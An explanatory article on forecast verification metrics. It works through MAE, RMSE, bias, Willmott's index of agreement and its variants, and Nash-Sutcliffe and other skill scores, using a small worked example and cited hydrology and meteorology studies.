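# Index of agreement, skill scores and the split of forecast error into systematic and unsystematic parts

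## Forecasts, observations and the basic measures of error

Forecast verification means comparing forecasts with what then happened, to judge how good the forecasts were. Weather services do it routinely. Hydrologists do the same with simulated river flows, and climate and air-quality modellers with simulated temperatures or pollutant levels. They more often call it model evaluation, and their "forecasts" may cover a past year for which measurements already exist, but the arithmetic is the same in all these fields. JWGFVR's *Forecast verification*, a guide by an international working group of meteorologists, gives the usual reasons for doing this: to see whether forecasts are improving, to find out what is wrong with them, and to compare one forecasting system with another.

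The oldest way to compare forecasts with observations is to look at a graph, and for a long time many modellers did nothing more. Stow, Jolliff and colleagues (2009), in *Skill assessment for coupled biological/physical models of marine systems*, reviewed 142 papers on ocean models published between 2000 and early 2007. In 68.3% of them they found only a basic comparison of model and data, usually by eye, sometimes with a remark that the match was "reasonable". Readers can check a number, unlike such a remark, provided everyone agrees on what it measures. Modellers have proposed many numerical scores, including the efficiency score that J. E. Nash and J. V. Sutcliffe introduced to hydrology in 1970 and the index of agreement that the geographer Cort Willmott proposed in 1981. Both are based on a few simpler measures of error.

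P denotes a forecast, O the matching observation, and n the number of such pairs. Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2025), in *Loss functions arising from the index of agreement*, distinguish between checking whether one model is good enough and choosing the best of several. A modeller checks a single model that is supposed to forecast the mean by testing whether its errors average roughly zero. To choose among models, the modeller computes each one's average penalty for error and takes the model with the lowest. Several models can pass the check on average error and still differ in their average penalties. The best model can change with the penalty used, so Tyralis and Papacharalampous want the modeller to name the penalty in advance.

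### Six pairs, worked by hand

*Decomposition of the mean absolute error (MAE) into systematic and unsystematic components* (Robeson and Willmott, 2023) uses a made-up data set of six pairs, small enough to work through on paper. The numbers have no units, but it may help to think of them as temperatures in degrees Celsius on six winter days.

| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
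| Observation, O | −3 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1.5 |
| Forecast, P | 0 | −4 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Error, P − O | 3 | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 | −3 | −1 |
| Size of error | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Squared error | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 5 |

The last column already holds three of the measures. The mean bias error (MBE) is the mean of the signed errors:

MBE = (1/n) Σ (Pᵢ − Oᵢ) = P̄ − Ō

where the bar marks a mean. Here it is −1: on average the forecasts run one degree too cold. Other writers call the same quantity the mean error, the average error or simply the bias. Some also subtract in the opposite order, so it pays to check the sign convention before deciding that a model runs cold.

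The mean absolute error (MAE) drops the signs before averaging:

MAE = (1/n) Σ |Pᵢ − Oᵢ|

It comes to 12/6 = 2. The typical forecast, in the plainest sense of "typical", misses by two degrees.

The mean squared error (MSE) averages the squares of the errors, and the root-mean-square error (RMSE) takes the square root of the result:

MSE = (1/n) Σ (Pᵢ − Oᵢ)²  and  RMSE = √MSE

The MSE is 30/6 = 5 squared degrees, a unit that is hard to interpret. Its square root, the RMSE, is 2.24 degrees. Squaring also gives larger errors more weight. The two errors of 3 (pairs 1 and 6) make up half of the total absolute error (6 out of 12) but 60% of the total squared error (18 out of 30).

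Two more quantities describe the forecasts and the observations separately. The standard deviation measures how widely a set of values spreads about its own mean:

sₒ = √[(1/n) Σ (Oᵢ − Ō)²]  and  sₚ = √[(1/n) Σ (Pᵢ − P̄)²]

For the observations, the squared deviations from 1.5 add up to 53.5, so sₒ = √(53.5/6) = 2.99. For the forecasts the sum is 35.5 and sₚ = 2.43. The forecasts therefore vary less than the weather did. (Much statistical software divides by n − 1 where these formulas divide by n, and would return 3.27 and 2.66. With six pairs the difference shows; with six hundred it hardly would.)

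The correlation coefficient r measures how closely forecasts and observations rise and fall together along a straight line:

r = Σ (Pᵢ − P̄)(Oᵢ − Ō) / (n sₚ sₒ)

The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1. A value of 1 means that all the points on a plot of P against O lie exactly on a rising straight line, and −1 means that they lie exactly on a falling one. In the example, the products add up to 32.5, and r = 32.5/43.6 = 0.75. Pair 2, where forecast and observation are both far below their means, contributes nearly half of that sum. Stow and colleagues warn that a few extreme values can determine the correlation for the whole set.

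### What each measure leaves out

Suppose a second forecaster had issued the six observed values in reverse order: 5, 4, 3, 2, −2, −3. The mean forecast would equal the mean observation, 1.5, so the MBE would be zero. The standard deviations would also match. But the forecasts would be very poor, with 5 degrees forecast for the coldest day and −3 for the warmest, an MAE of 5 and an r of −0.89. The MBE misses this because errors of opposite sign cancel, and the means and standard deviations miss it because they don't depend on which forecast was issued for which day.

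Errors can cancel in real models too. Legates and McCabe (1999), in *Evaluating the use of "goodness-of-fit" measures in hydrologic and hydroclimatic model validation*, compared three ways of estimating potential evapotranspiration (roughly, the water that soil and plants would lose if they never ran short) with measurements at Baton Rouge, Louisiana, for 1981 to 1983. The Thornthwaite method, which needs little more than the monthly air temperature, gave a mean little more than 1 mm from the observed three-year mean. The van Bavel method, which also uses daily data on sunshine, wind and humidity, gave a mean more than 5 mm too high. Judged by MBE alone, Thornthwaite is much better, but its estimates were too high in summer and too low in winter, and its errors were on average nearly three times as large as van Bavel's.

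Correlation has the opposite weakness, because it is unaffected by a constant shift or positive rescaling of the forecasts. Its formula subtracts each set's mean and divides by each set's standard deviation, which removes both. Suppose we double each of the six observations, add 10 and issue the results as forecasts: 4, 6, 14, 16, 18, 20. These forecasts are too warm by 11.5 degrees on average, but they lie on a straight line when plotted against the observations, so r = 1. The original six forecasts missed by only 2 degrees but had a lower r of 0.75. Legates and McCabe show that the square of r, which hydrologists often report, equals 1 whenever P = A·O + B, for any B and any nonzero A, including negative values of A, for which the forecasts go down when the observations go up.

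Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Performance metrics in machine learning*, built a test case that shows how far correlation can mislead. They took 21 values between 40 and 60 and a forecast that was always 15 too high. Its correlation was 1.00 and its MAE was 15. A constant forecast of 50, which carries no information about any particular case, had an MAE of 5.24. (Its correlation is undefined, because its standard deviation is zero and the formula would divide by zero.) A high r is still useful as a hint that a forecast may be easy to repair, in this case by subtracting 15. But it can be badly misleading about the accuracy of the forecasts that people actually received.

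The MAE and the RMSE detect both kinds of failure, because any gap between a forecast and its observation adds to them. However, they don't show the direction of the errors, which matters to a farmer worried about frost. If every error in the table changed sign, so that forecasts that were too cold became too warm by the same amount, the MBE would go from −1 to 1, but the MAE would stay at 2 and the RMSE at 2.24. Both measures also have the units of the variable, which is useful for judging how many degrees a forecast is likely to miss by but makes it hard to compare a temperature forecast with a rainfall forecast.

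The RMSE also combines a steady offset and day-to-day scatter in one number. Its square equals the square of the MBE plus the variance of the signed errors (the square of their standard deviation), which in the example is 5 = 1 + 4. *Forecast verification using information and noise* (2025), a report from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), describes this as a practical problem because it makes conventional forecasts harder to compare with machine-learning forecasts.

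Every measure has limitations like these, so it is sensible to report several. Legates and McCabe recommend at least one error measure in the units of the variable and at least one dimensionless score, along with the means and standard deviations of the forecasts and observations.

### Why the measures always come in the same order

In the example, the absolute value of the MBE is 1, the MAE is 2 and the RMSE is 2.24. For any data set, the absolute value of the MBE never exceeds the MAE, and the MAE never exceeds the RMSE.

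Positive and negative errors offset each other in the MBE but not in the MAE, which averages their absolute values. The positive errors in the table add up to 3 and the negative ones to −9, so the MBE is (3 − 9)/6 = −1 and the MAE is (3 + 9)/6 = 2. Offsetting can only reduce the size of the total, so the MAE is never smaller than the absolute value of the MBE. The two are equal when no errors have opposite signs, as with the forecast that was 15 too high every time.

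For the step from MAE to RMSE, consider how much the sizes of the errors vary about their own mean, which is the MAE. Their variance is the mean of (|P − O| − MAE)². Multiply out the square, average each term, and what remains is

MSE − MAE²

A variance cannot be negative, so the MSE is at least the square of the MAE, and the RMSE is at least the MAE. In the example, the variance is 5 − 4 = 1. Willmott, Ackleson and colleagues (1985) pointed out this identity in *Statistics for the Evaluation and Comparison of Models*. Legates and McCabe later wrote, more cautiously, that experience shows the inequality holds "for the range of most values", but it always holds.

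The identity lets a reader recover the standard deviation of the error sizes from a published MAE and RMSE. Willmott and colleagues tested two models of the wind at a buoy about 300 km off Charleston, South Carolina, against 728 observations from the spring of 1979. The first, a rule of thumb that doubled the wind speed at the coast and kept the direction, had an MAE of 6.54 metres per second and an RMSE of 7.63. The second, a statistical model by Weisberg and Pietrafesa, had an MAE of 4.79 and an RMSE of 5.45. Subtracting the squared MAE from the squared RMSE and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 3.9 for the rule of thumb and 2.6 for the statistical model. The statistical model's errors were therefore both smaller on average and less variable in size.

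Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura (2017), in *Climate and other models may be more accurate than reported*, give the upper limit of the RMSE as √n times the MAE, which it reaches when a single pair contains all the error. With six pairs and an MAE of 2 degrees, the RMSE is 2 degrees if every forecast misses by 2 degrees, and 4.90 degrees if one misses by 12 degrees and the other five are perfect. The RMSE alone does not show how much of it comes from the average miss and how much from a few very large ones.

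### Accuracy, precision and skill

Accuracy and precision are near-synonyms in ordinary speech, but they have distinct meanings in forecast evaluation. Willmott and colleagues define accuracy as the extent to which a model's predictions approach reliable observations obtained independently of the model. Precision is the degree to which the predictions approach a linear function of those observations. The doubled-and-shifted forecasts are therefore perfectly precise but very inaccurate. This differs from the laboratory meaning of precision, which is getting the same reading twice. In principle, a modeller can make precise forecasts accurate by reversing the linear relationship, but this removes less of the error from imprecise forecasts. Willmott and colleagues found the statistical wind model more accurate and more precise than the rule of thumb, and thought that adjusting its parameters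 for the spring season should improve its accuracy further. They judged that simple refinement had only a remote chance of meaningfully improving the rule of thumb.

Skill is accuracy relative to a baseline, a simple forecast that takes no special knowledge to produce. JWGFVR mentions persistence, which repeats the latest observation, and climatology, which gives the long-term average. The comparison matters because where the temperature barely changes, even a forecaster with no special knowledge will have a small MAE. For the six pairs, forecasting the observed mean of 1.5 degrees every day would have given an MAE of 2.67 and an RMSE of 2.99. The actual forecasts had an MAE of 2 and an RMSE of 2.24, so they show some skill against this baseline. Stow and colleagues, like many oceanographers, use "skill" more loosely to mean how well a model fits the data, with or without a baseline.

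All of these measures depend on the accuracy of the observations. Those of Willmott and colleagues assign all the error to P and treat O as free of error, and they tell users to remove any substantial errors from O beforehand. This is a strong assumption, because a thermometer may be badly sited, and a rain gauge samples one small spot in an area that the model treats as a single block. JWGFVR notes that most people ignore such errors, "rightly or wrongly", and thinks they can do so when the errors in the observations are much smaller than those expected in the forecasts. Otherwise, part of the MAE or RMSE attributed to the model comes from errors in the observations.

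Most of the disagreement is about what to do with the errors once they have been computed. ECMWF's *Score definitions and requirements* makes the RMSE mandatory for most variables, while Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura want scientists to stop reporting it as an average error. Researchers also disagree about whether a score should run between fixed limits or have a zero that means "no better than the baseline", how much of a model's "systematic" error can be corrected, and which model to prefer when two respectable measures rank the models differently.

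## The index of agreement: scoring error against its largest possible size

In the early 1980s modellers commonly reported the correlation coefficient r, or its square, as evidence that a model worked. In *On the validation of models*, Willmott (1981) judged r, r² and the usual tests of their statistical significance inadequate for this purpose. In *Some Comments on the Evaluation of Model Performance*, Willmott (1982) called correlation "an insufficient and often misleading measure of accuracy". Correlation ignores bias and scale, and significance tests don't help, because they only show whether r is distinguishable from zero. With 728 independent pairs, an r of 0.1 is significant at the usual 5% level, although a linear regression on the forecasts would account for only 1% of the variance in the observations.

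Hydrologists had already tried to correct r. In 1975 R. H. McCuen and W. M. Snyder multiplied it by the standard deviation of the observations divided by that of the forecasts, so that a model with exaggerated swings would score lower. Legates and McCabe advise against this adjustment. It ignores any difference between the means, and although it was meant to penalise the wrong spread, it can raise the correlation, even past 1, when forecasts vary too little. The six winter forecasts have a standard deviation of 2.43, against 2.99 for the observations, so the adjustment raises their r from 0.75 to 0.92.

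Willmott recommended the RMSE and related measures instead, and proposed a new score to use alongside them, the index of agreement d. It has no units but still falls when the forecasts are biased or badly scaled.

### From the triangle inequality to d

Take one pair and mark the forecast P, the observation O and the observed mean Ō on a number line. The direct route from P to O has length |P − O|. A route that goes by way of the observed mean has length |P − Ō| + |O − Ō|, and a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

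|Pᵢ − Oᵢ| ≤ |Pᵢ − Ō| + |Oᵢ − Ō|

This is the triangle inequality, and the right-hand side is the potential error of the pair. It is the largest error possible for a forecast and an observation at those two distances from the mean, and it occurs when they lie on opposite sides of the mean. For a given observation, a forecast can miss by more than this only if it is further from the mean, which also increases the potential error.

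Neither side of the inequality is negative, so squaring both keeps the order. Adding up the squares over all pairs keeps it as well:

Σ (Pᵢ − Oᵢ)² ≤ Σ (|Pᵢ − Ō| + |Oᵢ − Ō|)²

Dividing the left side by the right therefore gives a ratio between 0 and 1. Subtracting that ratio from one makes high values good:

d = 1 − Σ (Pᵢ − Oᵢ)² / Σ (|Pᵢ − Ō| + |Oᵢ − Ō|)²

For the six pairs, with an observed mean of 1.5, the working looks like this:

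| Pair | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from forecast to observed mean | 1.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 12 |
| Distance from observation to observed mean | 4.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 16 |
| Potential error | 6 | 9 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 28 |
| Squared potential error | 36 | 81 | 4 | 4 | 25 | 16 | 166 |
| Size of error | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 12 |
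| Squared error | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 9 | 30 |

So d = 1 − 30/166 = 0.82. In pairs 3 and 4, the mean lies between the forecast and the observation, so their distances from the mean add up to the distance between them, and the error equals the potential error. In pair 2, both values lie well below the mean, and the error is 2 while the potential error is 9.

The index reaches 1 only if every forecast is exactly right. It falls to 0 if every error equals its largest possible size. Tyralis and Papacharalampous prove that changing the units does not affect the index. Converting the example to Fahrenheit multiplies every difference by 1.8, while the 32 added to each value cancels out. Both sums therefore grow by a factor of 3.24, to 97.2 and 537.84, and their ratio stays the same.

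That invariance holds only when forecasts and observations change together. Shifting or stretching the forecasts alone changes d, as Willmott intended. For the doubled-and-shifted forecasts (4, 6, 14, 16, 18 and 20), the squared errors sum to 847 and the squared potential errors to 1,383, so d is 0.39. These forecasts have a higher correlation than the original six but a lower index of agreement (0.39 against 0.82), and the original six would be more useful to someone deciding what to wear.

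### Absolute values in place of squares

Nothing in the argument depends on the exponent 2. Willmott and colleagues gave a general version in 1985, which for any positive exponent j reads

dⱼ = 1 − Σ |Pᵢ − Oᵢ|ʲ / Σ (|Pᵢ − Ō| + |Oᵢ − Ō|)ʲ

Setting j = 2 gives the original index, and j = 1 gives the modified index of agreement, d1, which uses the absolute errors without squaring them. From the sums in the table, d1 = 1 − 12/28 = 0.57.

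Willmott and colleagues saw little use for exponents other than 1, which they thought weight the errors arbitrarily unless there is a physical reason for them. They made an exception for 2 because squares fit the familiar mathematics of variance and allow a modeller to split the error into systematic and unsystematic parts. They also allowed a separate weight for each pair, since the cells of a latitude-longitude grid shrink towards the poles and an unweighted sum would count the Arctic too heavily. They extended the index to quantities with a direction, such as wind. Each distance is then the length of the vector between two velocities, and the triangle inequality applies to the triangle these vectors form.

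In 1985 they still put d in the core set of measures, with d1 as a useful supplement. They described d1 as the more conservative of the two because it is normally lower. In their 1999 review of the field, Legates and McCabe preferred d1 outright, arguing that squaring gives large differences an arbitrarily large influence. In the example, pair 2, a very cold day forecast as even colder, supplies 32% of the denominator of d1 (9 out of 28) and 49% of the denominator of d (81 out of 166).

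Squaring also pushes the scores towards 1. If every error is half its potential, d1 is 0.5 but d is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. If every error is a fifth of its potential, d1 is 0.8 and d is 0.96. A middling model therefore gets a respectable d, and good models all score close to 1. Mahoney (2023), in *waywiser*, a guide to a software package for checking spatial models, reports Willmott's later observation that d1 approaches 1 more slowly and so separates good models better.

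The crowding matters because Legates and McCabe think most readers interpret any score between 0 and 1 as they would the square of r, for which 0.5 means that the model explains half the variance, and therefore consider 0.5 mediocre. To such readers, d will make a model look better than it is. Legates and McCabe found d1 closer to what these readers expect. This happens to hold for the six pairs, where the square of r is 0.56, d1 is 0.57 and d is 0.82.

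Pereira, Meschiatti and colleagues, in *On the performance of three indices of agreement* (2018), tested whether the leniency of d can lead to a wrong choice of model. They used artificial errors of several kinds and sizes. They also used a real case in which they expected a bad result, judging daily evapotranspiration estimates from Thornthwaite's temperature-based method against the much fuller Penman-Monteith calculation. They concluded that relying on the original index can lead to choosing a model that performs poorly, and that the newer versions are more rigorous.

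The rule that d exceeds d1 has exceptions at the bottom of the scale, as Legates and McCabe noticed. For example, suppose the forecasts are the six observations in reverse order (5, 4, 3, 2, −2, −3). The errors sum to 30 against potential errors of 32, which gives a d1 of 0.06. The squared errors sum to 202 against 208 for the squared potential errors, which gives a d of 0.03. Few modellers will publish scores that low, so in practice d1 gives the lower score.

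### A yardstick that depends on the forecast

A deeper objection still applies when absolute values replace squares. The denominator includes the distance from each forecast P to the observed mean, so the scale used to score a model depends partly on its own forecasts. Two models tested on the same observations will usually have different denominators.

Because of this, a strictly better set of forecasts can get a lower d. In pair 2 the forecast was −4 and the observation −2. If the forecaster had got that day exactly right and changed nothing else, the sum of squared errors would fall from 30 to 26. The potential error of the pair would also fall, from 9 to 7, reducing the sum of squared potential errors from 166 to 134. The score would then drop from 0.819 to 1 − 26/134 = 0.806, because the correction takes 13% off the numerator and 19% off the denominator.

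The same correction raises d1 from 0.57 to 0.62 (1 − 10/26). d1 never falls when a single forecast moves towards its observation without passing it. The move reduces the error by some amount and the potential error by at most that amount. Subtracting the same amount from the top and bottom of a fraction below one makes it smaller, so the ratio of error to potential error cannot rise. A forecast that overshoots its observation can still lower d1, even if it ends up closer. Had the forecaster said −0.5 for pair 2, the error would have shrunk from 2 to 1.5, but the potential error would have shrunk from 9 to 5.5, and d1 would have dropped to 0.53 (1 − 11.5/24.5). Still, correcting a forecast to match its observation exactly never lowers d1, which is a better argument for the index than the general complaint about squares.

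The dependence can also distort a comparison between two different models, even with d1. Willmott and colleagues tested two wind models, a rule of thumb and a statistical model, which scored 0.53 and 0.57 on d1 and 0.74 and 0.80 on the original index. Both gaps are small given that the statistical model's MAE was 27% lower, at 4.79 metres per second against 6.54. Dividing each MAE by one minus its d1 gives an average potential error of about 13.9 metres per second for the rule of thumb and 11.1 for the statistical model. The rule of thumb's winds varied far too much, with a standard deviation of 8.62 metres per second against 6.97 in the observations and 5.16 for the statistical model. The excess variation enlarged its potential errors and so raised its score. With the rule of thumb's denominator, the statistical model would have scored about 0.66 on d1.

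Willmott and colleagues checked whether so small a gap could be due to chance. No simple formula gives the uncertainty of d or d1, so they used the bootstrap, which draws many new samples at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and recomputes the score for each to see how much it varies. The 95% intervals for d1 ran from 0.51 to 0.55 for the rule of thumb and from 0.55 to 0.59 for the statistical model, and they concluded that the difference was real. The intervals are probably too narrow, because the method treats the errors as independent. These errors came at three-hour steps, and they note that wind speed errors close together in time tended to be similar. The conclusion is still likely to hold because the gap in the MAE was 1.75 metres per second, but a conclusion based on a smaller gap might not.

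According to Mahoney, Willmott accepted the objection about the denominator some 25 years after the 1985 paper and, with two colleagues, proposed the refined index dr, which compares the error with a quantity computed only from the observations. Tyralis and Papacharalampous keep the forecasts in the denominator. They object that d adds the two distances pair by pair before squaring, which does not correspond to any single distance between the whole sets of forecasts and observations. They instead compute the overall distance of the forecasts from the observed mean and the overall distance of the observations from it, add the two, and square the total. In the example the two distances are √41.5 = 6.44 and √53.5 = 7.31, the squared total is 189.2, and the score is 1 − 30/189.2 = 0.84. The new version is easier to analyse, and a modeller who uses it to fit a straight line can write the solution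 as a formula, which nobody has found for d. However, it does not reduce the crowding, because the new denominator is never smaller than the old one and so the score is never lower.

The observed mean is also open to question as the reference point, since the triangle inequality holds for any point. Legates and McCabe propose replacing the mean with a better baseline, such as the average for the season. A model of monthly evaporation would then get less credit for merely predicting more evaporation in July than in January. Tyralis and Papacharalampous add that the median suits absolute values better than the mean. With the median of the six observations, 2.5, the potential errors sum to 30 and d1 becomes 0.60.

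### What a value between 0 and 1 means

A score of 1 is easy to interpret. The other end of the scale is not. Forecasting the observed mean of 1.5 on all six days gives a d of exactly 0, because each forecast sits on the mean and each error equals its potential. Its MAE is 2.67. The forecasts in reverse order have an MAE of 5 and score slightly higher, at 0.03. If the weather never changes at all, any error, even a tenth of a degree, makes d zero. A zero can therefore come from a dull forecast, a terrible one or a very good one for a place with no weather. (Nor is the mean the best constant to issue if one wants a high d, as Tyralis and Papacharalampous prove.)

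A d of 0.5 means that the squared errors add up to half the squared potential errors. This meaning is precise, but few people have a sense of how large a squared potential error should be. For this reason, Legates and McCabe slightly prefer a skill score, which is zero when a model does only as well as its baseline, even though they consider the interpretation of d1 more conventional.

Defenders of the index can reasonably point to its fixed limits. Willmott and colleagues conceded from the start that a score without units is hard to interpret physically, and they gave the index limits of 0 and 1 to make it easier to understand. The limits also help when a modeller averages scores over, say, 50 stations, because one very poor station can lower the average by at most 0.02. A skill score has no lower limit, so one station can lower the average without limit. The index's scale also resembles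 that of the square of r, which scientists already know. Tyralis and Papacharalampous, who criticize the formula, list its fixed range among its attractions, though they say only that environmental scientists often perceive such scores as easier to interpret.

The index has a bounded range because its denominator depends on the forecasts. A forecast can miss by any amount, so only a denominator that grows with the forecasts can keep the ratio below one. The denominator therefore changes from model to model.

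The best defence of the index is that nobody should use it alone. Willmott and colleagues presented it alongside the RMSE and its systematic and unsystematic parts, the MAE, the means and standard deviations, and plots of the data. With these, most of the faults described above are easy to catch. In the wind study, the gap in d1 is only 0.04, but the MAE shows that the statistical model was nearly 2 metres per second closer on average. The index adds only a rough idea of whether the errors are large or small for a variable with that much spread. It does not help decide which of two models is better, because the error measures already show that.

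### One name, several formulas

The index is still in regular use, but its name now refers to more than one formula. Deignan, González Sopeña and colleagues (2025), in *Portability of short term wind power forecasting*, tested two machine-learning methods that forecast the output of wind farms in Ireland, Scotland and England six hours ahead. Their "index of agreement" is the original d, which uses squares. They report it alongside the normalised MAE and RMSE, the bias and other measures, as defenders of the index recommend.

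Their results also show d crowding near 1. Across twelve combinations of farm, method and time step, it ranges only from 0.92 to 0.98, while the normalised MAE ranges from 8.0% down to 3.4%. The best result has less than half the average error of the worst, but this is hard to see from d itself. The difference is clearer in the distance of d from 1, which is more than four times as large for the worst result (0.081) as for the best (0.018).

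Dai, Liu and colleagues, in *Rethinking Machine Learning Weather Normalisation* (2025), modelled nitrogen oxides at two London sites, one beside the busy Marylebone Road and one in North Kensington. They also reported an "index of agreement", with values from 0.80 to 0.84, next to the RMSE and its systematic and unsystematic parts. But they used the formula for dr, which takes absolute values and runs from −1 to 1, so scores of 0.98 for the wind forecasts and 0.84 for the pollution model don't show that the wind forecasts were better. Mahoney computed three versions of the index for the same predictions, from a linear model tested on simulated data, and got 0.919 for d, 0.729 for d1 and 0.759 for dr, a difference of up to 0.19 from the choice of formula alone.

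Packages for the R programming language use similar names for different versions of the index. The package metrica documents a function as *Willmott's Index of Agreement (d)*, while growR documents one as *Willmott Index* that returns the 2012 version. A modeller who switches packages may therefore get a different score for the same model. A negative value must be dr, since d and d1 cannot go below 0, but published values are nearly always positive, and readers then need the formula to identify the index.

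## Skill scores: scoring error against a baseline forecast

A skill score compares a model's error with the error of a simple baseline forecast, such as predicting the average temperature every day, to show whether the model was more accurate. The six winter forecasts have an index of agreement of 0.82, but that number alone doesn't show whether they were better than the baseline.

Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, gives a general formula that works for any measure of accuracy A:

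skill score = (A of the forecasts − A of the baseline) / (A of a perfect forecast − A of the baseline)

The numerator is the forecaster's improvement on the baseline. The denominator is the improvement that a perfect forecaster would have made. Perfect forecasts have no error, so if A is an error measure such as the MAE or the MSE, the formula shortens to

skill score = 1 − (average error of the forecasts) / (average error of the baseline)

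A score of 1 means no error, and 0 means the same average error as the baseline. A forecast with three quarters of the baseline's error scores 0.25, and one with twice the baseline's error scores −1. The score has no lower limit.

### Efficiency, with squares and without

The skill score that hydrologists know best comes from Nash and Sutcliffe (1970), in *River flow forecasting through conceptual models part I*. They complained that modellers did not always present results in a way that let others judge which model was more efficient. Their remedy was to add up the squared differences between computed and observed river flow, and then to compute the same sum with the mean observed flow in place of the model's output. They called the second sum the "no model" value. A model's efficiency was the proportion of it that the model removed:

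NSE = 1 − Σ (Pᵢ − Oᵢ)² / Σ (Oᵢ − Ō)²

For the six pairs, NSE = 1 − 30/53.5 = 0.44. In *Learning with the Nash-Sutcliffe loss*, Tyralis and Papacharalampous (2026) describe the NSE as comparing the model's MSE with that of a benchmark that always predicts the mean of the test sample. They exclude the case where all observations are equal, because the formula would then divide by zero.

Legates and McCabe replaced the squares with absolute values, as Willmott had done for the index of agreement, and called the result the modified coefficient of efficiency:

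E1 = 1 − Σ |Pᵢ − Oᵢ| / Σ |Oᵢ − Ō|

The absolute errors sum to 12 and the distances of the observations from their mean sum to 16, so E1 = 1 − 12/16 = 0.25. The forecaster's MAE is 2 degrees, a quarter less than the baseline's 2.67.

The NSE of 0.44 measures the reduction in squared error, from 8.92 to 5 squared degrees. The RMSE fell from 2.99 to 2.24 degrees, again a quarter, so most of the gap between 0.44 and 0.25 comes from measuring error in squared degrees. A model needs an NSE of 0.75 before its RMSE is half that of the baseline, so readers who take the NSE as the percentage of error removed will usually overrate the model.

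The main advantage of these scores is that they distinguish between poor forecasts. On the index of agreement, forecasting the observed mean every day scores as badly as forecasting the six observations in reverse order. On the NSE, the constant forecast scores 0, while the reversed forecasts score −2.78 because their total squared error is nearly four times the baseline's. The reversed forecasts score −0.88 on E1.

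A negative score means that the forecasts as issued were worse than the baseline, but the model may still contain information. The doubled-and-shifted forecasts (4, 6, 14, 16, 18 and 20) have an NSE of −14.8, yet subtracting 10 from each and halving the result would make them perfect.

Wheatcroft raises three objections to skill scores. The first concerns the perfect forecast in the denominator. Weather forecasters start from imperfect measurements of the atmosphere, so even a flawless model would make errors. An NSE of 0.44 may be close to the best anyone could achieve or far below it, and we can't tell which from the score alone. The second objection is that skill scores are biased in small samples. Wheatcroft imagines two forecasters whose errors follow the same normal distribution, and scores one against the other over N occasions. They are equally good, so the skill score ought to average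 zero, but its expected value is −2/(N − 2), which is −0.02 for 100 forecasts and −0.5 for six. The bias arises because the ratio of errors can become very large when the baseline forecaster is lucky, but can't fall below zero when the baseline forecaster is unlucky. The NSE has a different kind of baseline, so these figures don't carry over exactly, but they are a good reason to treat the 0.44 only as an example of the calculation.

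The third objection, which concerns scores for probability forecasts, is that converting them into skill scores removes a useful interpretation of how much two forecasting systems differ. Wheatcroft prefers to report the difference between the two systems' scores, which is also unbiased. For the six pairs, the difference in MAE is 0.67 degrees.

### Which baseline?

The observed mean is very easy to beat in many places, though it is a natural first choice of baseline. J. E. Nash, who had introduced the efficiency score, made this point in 1978 with M. Garrick and C. Cunnane. Legates and McCabe quote them as calling comparison with the mean "unnecessarily primitive". They had noticed that even poor models reached efficiencies of 80 or 90%, and that the best models did not score much higher. The clearest case is rivers that run high every summer and low every winter, where any model that accounts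 for the time of year will beat a constant.

*Do Nash values have value?*, by Schaefli and Gupta (2007), shows how much of a high score the seasons can supply. For three Alpine rivers they forecast each day's flow as the average flow on that calendar date, with no model of the river at all:

| River | NSE of the hydrological model | NSE of the calendar-day average |
|---|---|---|
| Rhone | 0.94 | 0.83 |
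| Lonza | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Drance | 0.90 | 0.84 |

A forecast that simply repeats the average flow for each calendar day can score well on Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE). Ruzzante, Knoben and colleagues explain why in *High Nash Sutcliffe Efficiencies conceal poor simulations of interannual variance*. If a modeller computes these averages from the test period itself, their NSE equals the share of the total variance that comes from the regular seasonal cycle. On the Drance, that share was 84% of the variance in daily flow, so the averages would score 0.84, and a model could beat them only by explaining some of the remaining 16%.

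A modeller can switch to the stricter baseline without going back to the data, provided both efficiencies refer to the same observations:

skill against the new baseline = (NSE of model − NSE of baseline) / (1 − NSE of baseline)

Nash and Sutcliffe used this formula in 1970 to decide whether a new model component was worth keeping, with the model before the addition as the baseline. For the Alpine rivers, it gives 0.65 for the Rhone, 0.71 for the Lonza and 0.38 for the Drance. Schaefli and Gupta report lower values, 0.55, 0.62 and 0.22, and rounding can't explain the difference. The Drance model is much the weakest in both sets, which is not apparent from its NSE of 0.90.

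The observed mean also has an advantage that no real forecaster enjoys. Nobody knows the mean of the test period until the test is over, so nobody could have issued it as a forecast. It is also the best constant in hindsight as far as squared error goes. For any other constant c,

Σ (Oᵢ − c)² = Σ (Oᵢ − Ō)² + n (Ō − c)²

If earlier winters had averaged 0.5 degrees and the baseline forecast had been that value every day, its squared errors would sum to 59.5 instead of 53.5, and the skill of the six forecasts would rise from 0.44 to 0.50. The observed mean is therefore slightly too hard to beat as a baseline, except where the seasons are strong, when it is too easy to beat.

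The median is the constant forecast that minimizes absolute error. Forecasting the median, 2.5 degrees, every day would have given an absolute error of 15, compared with 16 for the mean, and therefore an E1 of 0.06. A forecaster with no knowledge of individual days can thus score above zero on E1.

A baseline taken from the test sample can make a skill score unfair, and it can also give forecasters a reason to report something other than what they believe. Jolliffe and Stephenson discuss scores for probability forecasts, such as "a 30% chance of frost", in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*. A score is proper if forecasters get their best expected result by stating what they really believe. A common skill score for probability forecasts is proper when the baseline frequency comes from separate data but not when it comes from the test sample, although this problem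 disappears as the sample grows.

Forecasts a day or two ahead can also be scored against persistence, which repeats the previous day's value. If the six observations came from consecutive days, persistence would have missed by 1, 4, 1, 1 and 1 degrees on days 2 to 6, an MAE of 1.6. The actual forecasts missed by 1.8 degrees on average over those days, so their skill against persistence is 1 − 1.8/1.6 = −0.125, even though they are better than the mean. The made-up temperatures rise from day to day, which favours persistence.

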